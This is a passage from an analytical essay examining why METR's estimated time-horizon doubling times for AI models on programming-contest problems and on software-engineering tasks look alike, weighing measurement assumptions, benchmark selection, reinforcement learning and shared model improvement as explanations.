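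The choice of tasks also affects the fitted doubling time. When METR moved to its larger suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although most of the old tasks remained. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If changing some of the engineering tasks can shift the estimate by almost a fifth, a contest trend could easily differ from the engineering trend by a fifth and have the same underlying rate, or match it exactly and have a different one.

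A single model's horizon can change the estimated doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and a year later, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which is one doubling every 3.4 months. When METR (2026) left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stayed the same, the doubling time would be 4.2 months. Most of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. METR regards those successes as legitimate and sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the result.

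Moss also found that four different growth curves, including steady exponential growth and accelerating growth, fit METR's data about equally well. If growth is accelerating, the doubling time depends on the date, so doubling times in different domains should only be compared over the same months.

A similar doubling time doesn't imply a similar horizon either. METR's horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software and reasoning but were about 50 times shorter, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is almost two years behind and will stay that far behind as long as the rates are equal.

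### What determines a doubling time

Suppose that a model's log-odds of success on a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. The best models' ability rises by g a year, and difficulty rises by k each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which ability and difficulty are equal. After a year, ability has risen by g, so the models reach an even chance on tasks that are g/k doublings longer. The horizon therefore doubles every k/g years:

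doubling time = k / g

On this scale, k is the slope β from METR's formula. It is about 0.6 for engineering tasks and about 1.4 for LiveCodeBench with the assumed human times. The next table shows how fast ability would have to rise in each domain for the horizon to double every four months.

| | Engineering tasks | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in difficulty per doubling of length (k) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
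| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Required rise in ability per year (g) | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Success on a task that models complete 20% of the time now | 20% | 20% |
| Success on the same task a year later | 60% | 94% |

Two domains have the same doubling time when their ratios of k to g are equal, even if ability rises faster in one than in the other. In this example, a year of progress multiplies the odds of success on a given engineering task by six and on a given contest problem by 67. If contest ability had risen by 1.8 a year, as engineering ability did, the contest horizon would double every 9.3 months.

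So why would contest ability rise 2.3 times as fast, just enough to make up for the steeper slope? It could be a coincidence, but the statistical model that Liu and colleagues use offers another possibility. It gives each task a discrimination parameter a, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

log-odds of success = a × (ability − difficulty)

Increasing a multiplies both k and g by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the doubling time. If contest problems have 2.3 times the discrimination of engineering tasks, one ability improving at one rate would produce exactly the figures in the table. Such a difference is plausible because engineering tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty and models can fail them for many unrelated reasons, which flattens the curve.

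METR's own explanation for the steep slope is that hard contest problems are harder in ways other than being longer. That would increase k without increasing g. If contests and engineering drew on a shared ability, the contest horizon would then double about every nine months, outside the range of two to six months. For the rates to match under this explanation, models would have to be improving faster at contests than at engineering.

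### How the assumed human times affect the rate

If the LiveCodeBench times that Thomas Kwa gave from memory are all wrong by the same factor, the fitted doubling time does not change, as with METR's engineering tasks. But he assumed 8 minutes for easy problems and 40 for hard ones, and if hard problems take more than five times as long as easy ones, the fitted doubling time is too long.

At a hard-to-easy ratio of 5, hard tasks are log₂ 5, or 2.32, doublings longer than easy ones. At a ratio of 10, they are 3.32 doublings longer. The models' scores stay the same, so the same fall in success is spread over more doublings and k is smaller. If the times stretch evenly on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time shrinks to 2.32/3.32, or 70%, of its value at a ratio of 5. The last column applies this factor to an invented doubling time of four months.

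| Hard-to-easy ratio | Doublings from easy to hard | Doubling time relative to a ratio of 5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 146% | 5.9 months |
| 5 | 2.32 | 100% | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 3.32 | 70% | 2.8 months |
| 20 | 4.32 | 54% | 2.1 months |
| 40 | 5.32 | 44% | 1.7 months |

The same scores could therefore produce almost any doubling time in METR's range for software and reasoning. METR calculated that a ratio of 40 would make the contest slope equal to the engineering slope. At that ratio, however, the contest horizon would grow more than twice as fast as the engineering horizon, so no single ratio makes both the slopes and the doubling times match.

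A defensible choice can change the doubling time substantially, as it does in METR's mathematics results. For its mock version of the AIME contest, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Its adjustment for human success rates then raised that ratio from 5 to about 49. METR reports a doubling time of about three months, but it would be roughly seven months without the adjustment. METR made no such adjustment for LiveCodeBench. If humans solved 100% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones, the adjustment would give a ratio of 10 and shorten the doubling time by 30%.

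Errors in task length affect the engineering trend less, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Suppose the longest tasks take twice as long as METR estimates, and the error shrinks evenly to zero for the shortest. The true doubling time would then be about 7% shorter than the fitted one. On LiveCodeBench, whose assumed times run from 4 to 80 minutes, the same error would make it about 19% shorter.

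The protection is weaker for the recent engineering trend, the one that matters for the comparison. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from about five minutes to 320 minutes, or six doublings. A twofold error in the length of tasks at the upper end of this range, relative to those at the lower end, would change the doubling time by about 14%. Errors of this size are plausible. METR estimates that its experts come within a factor of four of the true task length 80% of the time, and it has only expert estimates for most of its tasks of eight hours or more.

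### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The formula k/g assumes that k is the same at every task length. But Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's engineering tasks where human time barely predicts difficulty for models, so k varies with task length. Kwa's assumed range for LiveCodeBench runs from 4 to 80 minutes, and about two-thirds of it lies below 30 minutes on a logarithmic scale.

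The main model estimates a hidden difficulty for each task from the successes and failures of all the AI models. A curve relates expected difficulty to human time. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can't fall. Individual tasks and families of similar tasks can be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

The statistical model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one AI model on the same task to have similar outcomes. In METR's data, all runs agree for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Ten successes on one task are therefore weaker evidence than one success on each of ten tasks.

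To check that the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their model beat a straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era. Time horizons changed most for six models that METR places between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the revised values fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same time horizons.

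In the formula, k is close to zero in the flat stretch, so a small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot. If k were 0.1 there and ability rose by 1.8 a year, the horizon would go from 2 to 30 minutes, almost four doublings, in under three months. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the same increase would take nearly 16 months, as it would for a contest horizon with a slope of 1.4 and a doubling time of four months.

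Contest and engineering horizons may therefore grow at similar rates only because METR's engineering rate is an average over tasks from seconds to many hours. Over part of the range that LiveCodeBench covers, the engineering horizon would have grown much faster. LiveCodeBench could have a flat stretch of its own, but the published fit would not show it, because Kwa assigned times to problems that the contest sites had already sorted by difficulty.

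Nguyen and Fithian's other main result makes the engineering trend look more solid. Their model also estimates each AI model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own revised horizons do. METR's trend line therefore mostly shows how fast ability rises, converted into minutes at one average rate. Neither statistical model uses release dates, so neither has exponential growth built in.

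### A general improvement in the same models

The simplest explanation is that the same models appear in both series and get better at most things from one generation to the next. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this, having fitted a single scale of model ability and task difficulty to METR's tasks, repository issues, machine-learning competitions, office work and security challenges. On the METR tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Doubling a task's length therefore adds 0.85 units of difficulty, so a time horizon that doubles every six months means ability rises by 1.7 units a year.

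The doubling time from Liu and colleagues is less independent of METR's result than it looks. They used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, so any distortion in those times carries over to their doubling time. Their collection shows that one scale works reasonably well for several kinds of engineering and professional work, but it contains no algorithm contests, so it doesn't show that contest problems belong on that scale.

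Growth in computing power could explain why the doubling times look similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons depend on training compute and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Developers train the same AI system for contests and engineering, so more compute could help with both. The paper also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone, but acknowledges that this is contestable.

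Steady growth in compute also doesn't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the earlier growth at about threefold a year and the recent growth at about tenfold. It argues that developers achieved this speedup without increasing compute any faster than before.

The best objection to a general improvement is that progress looks much slower on other kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. That is a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds a year, while a four-month doubling time implies a gain of 1.8 a year for engineering.

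The horizon for such work could still double every four months if k were only 0.12, which would mean that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time predicted success poorly in this study. METR would rightly exclude a benchmark with such a low slope from its main analysis. A four-month doubling time could reflect a sixfold yearly gain in the odds of success or a gain of about 40%, so equal doubling times are weak evidence of the same improvement unless k and g are also known.

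### Training on problems that programs can check

Contest problems and METR's engineering tasks both have automatic graders, so developers can use problems of either kind for reinforcement learning. If developers expanded this training in both domains at the same time, both horizons would grow quickly even if neither skill helped the other.

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Another LessWrong post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, argues that benchmarks in general favour the skills that AI models learn most easily. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can check for success, and developers can train models on such tasks.

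METR largely accepts this concern. Its note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) says that a gradable task suite will overestimate real-world ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. Some of the overlap may be quite specific. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks in METR's first suite that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Many of the listed tasks of about that length involve cybersecurity challenges or training machine-learning models, both of which OpenAI has said it targets. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

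Both estimated breaks come before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. Moss finds one in the engineering trend around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and the other is in early 2024. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models, or the breaks may have another cause. There are too few models on either side of the breaks to date them to within a few months.

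Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which is another reason to doubt that trainability matters most. If it did, one would expect models to improve faster on the tidier tasks. But even the messiest tasks in METR's suite have automatic graders, so the comparison can't show how fast models improve on work that no program can check.

### The year around the first reasoning models

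A one-time jump could make different long-run rates look alike. METR's LiveCodeBench series starts with a model from March 2024 and includes o4-mini from April 2025. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out near the middle of that period. The engineering doubling time of about four months also comes from 2024 and early 2025.

Suppose the horizon in one domain normally doubles every 12 months and in another every 6, but both make a one-time eightfold jump when reasoning models arrive. In the year of the jump, the first horizon doubles four times and the second five times. The fitted doubling times for that year are 3 and 2.4 months, which most people would call similar. The following year, they return to 12 and 6 months.

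The engineering data count against a single jump, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between February and November 2025, when reasoning models were already established. A longer expansion of reinforcement learning remains a possible explanation. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of developers' computing power. The second-hand figure of 110 days from late 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

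Contests have no similar check, because LiveCodeBench scores had levelled off by 2026 and the olympiad results give only lower bounds. The contest doubling time therefore comes almost entirely from one unusual year. Even a jump of the same size in both domains would not show whether they normally progress at the same rate.

### Record-setting models and benchmarks close to a breakthrough

METR fits its cross-domain trends only to models that set a new record at release. A series of records can never fall, so it looks smoother than actual progress. It can also rise when a model's horizon is overestimated by chance. Suppose ten models all have the same true horizon, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly matching METR's usual error bars of a factor of two in each direction. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be 0.77 doublings above the true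 value, so the record will appear to have grown by 70% without any progress.

This effect is too small to explain three doublings a year. When models are really improving, older ones soon have little chance of setting a record, and METR notes that errors tend to affect different models in the same direction. Tesla's self-driving software still had a doubling time of about 20 months, so fitting only records didn't make all domains look alike.

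The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. The cross-domain study says this preference could favour domains with fast progress. LiveCodeBench likewise left out harder problems because models at the time failed almost all of them.

This preference alone could produce a doubling time in the observed range. METR measures the LiveCodeBench trend between horizons of about 4 and 75 minutes, which is 4.2 doublings. If developers choose problems that models will master within one or two years, the horizon must double 4.2 times in that period, or once every 2.8 to 5.7 months. The range of horizons the benchmark covers and the time models take to master it would then account for most of METR's range of two to six months.

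The engineering trend is harder to explain by selection. It covers six years and about 13 doublings of task length, and METR added very short tasks later to measure old models. The trend also continued for models released after METR published its method. Selection could therefore explain why LiveCodeBench has a doubling time close to METR's, but not why the engineering horizon grew as it did. Self-driving is the only trend in the cross-domain study that doesn't come from a benchmark, and it is also the slowest. That fits the selection explanation, but driving differs from programming in so many other ways that this single case is weak evidence.

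shash42 goes further and argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. To show this, shash42 estimated horizons from each model's average score alone, with a fixed slope of 0.7, and got the same kind of trend. A METR employee replied that the trend also survives with other curves. In the employee's view, it arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' average scores rise at a roughly constant rate.

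This reply is a partial concession. If a benchmark's tasks are spread in this way and longer tasks are harder, a steady rise in the average score produces exponential growth in the horizon. A commenter on the post put the average scores at 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, and this nine-point rise corresponds to roughly a threefold increase in horizon. But the method doesn't determine how fast scores rise, so it can explain why the trends in both domains are straight lines on a logarithmic chart but not why their slopes are similar.

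### Coincidence

With such wide ranges, the doubling times could also be similar by chance. If the doubling times of unrelated domains were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between two and 20 months, roughly the fastest and slowest in METR's study, a domain chosen at random would have a 48% chance of falling between two and six months. A contest trend in that range would therefore not be surprising.

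Agreement across several benchmarks is stronger evidence than a single match, but the benchmarks aren't independent. METR used many of the same models, measured them over similar periods and, for several benchmarks, relied on Kwa's estimates of human times. One commenter on *The "Length" of "Horizons"* thought the cross-domain results might double the odds that time horizons work as a measure across domains. An update of that size also seems about right for the similarity between contest and engineering rates. It makes a common cause somewhat more likely, but it would be almost as likely under the alternatives.

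### An observation that would separate the explanations

The most informative test would be whether a change in one domain's growth rate appears in the other at the same time. If the engineering doubling time went from four months to eight because models were improving more slowly, a common cause should also slow progress in contests. If the doubling times look similar because of the choice of benchmarks or the assumed human times, we would not expect the contest rate to change until someone replaced the problems or revised the times.

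The test requires a fixed set of contest problems that take people from a few minutes to several days, chosen before anyone looks at model results. One group of people would have to attempt every problem, and their time would have to be recorded even on the problems they failed. Researchers could then run the same models, from 2023 onwards, on these problems and on METR's engineering tasks, and estimate k and g separately for each half-year. LiveCodeBench is too easy for this, and its hard-to-easy ratio is an assumption.

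A slowdown in compute growth would be a natural experiment on whether compute drives the trends in both contests and engineering. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of compute should double the doubling time. If compute is the common driver, this should happen in both domains.

Researchers could also test the role of reasoning training by running the models without written reasoning. If written reasoning causes the fast growth in both domains, both horizons should grow more slowly without it. If only the contest horizon grew more slowly, the engineering trend would need a different explanation.

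The closest existing evidence is the comparison of eight pairs of successive models from the summer of 2026, in which contest and engineering scores moved in the same direction in six pairs. If the changes were unrelated, they would agree in six or more pairs about one time in seven.
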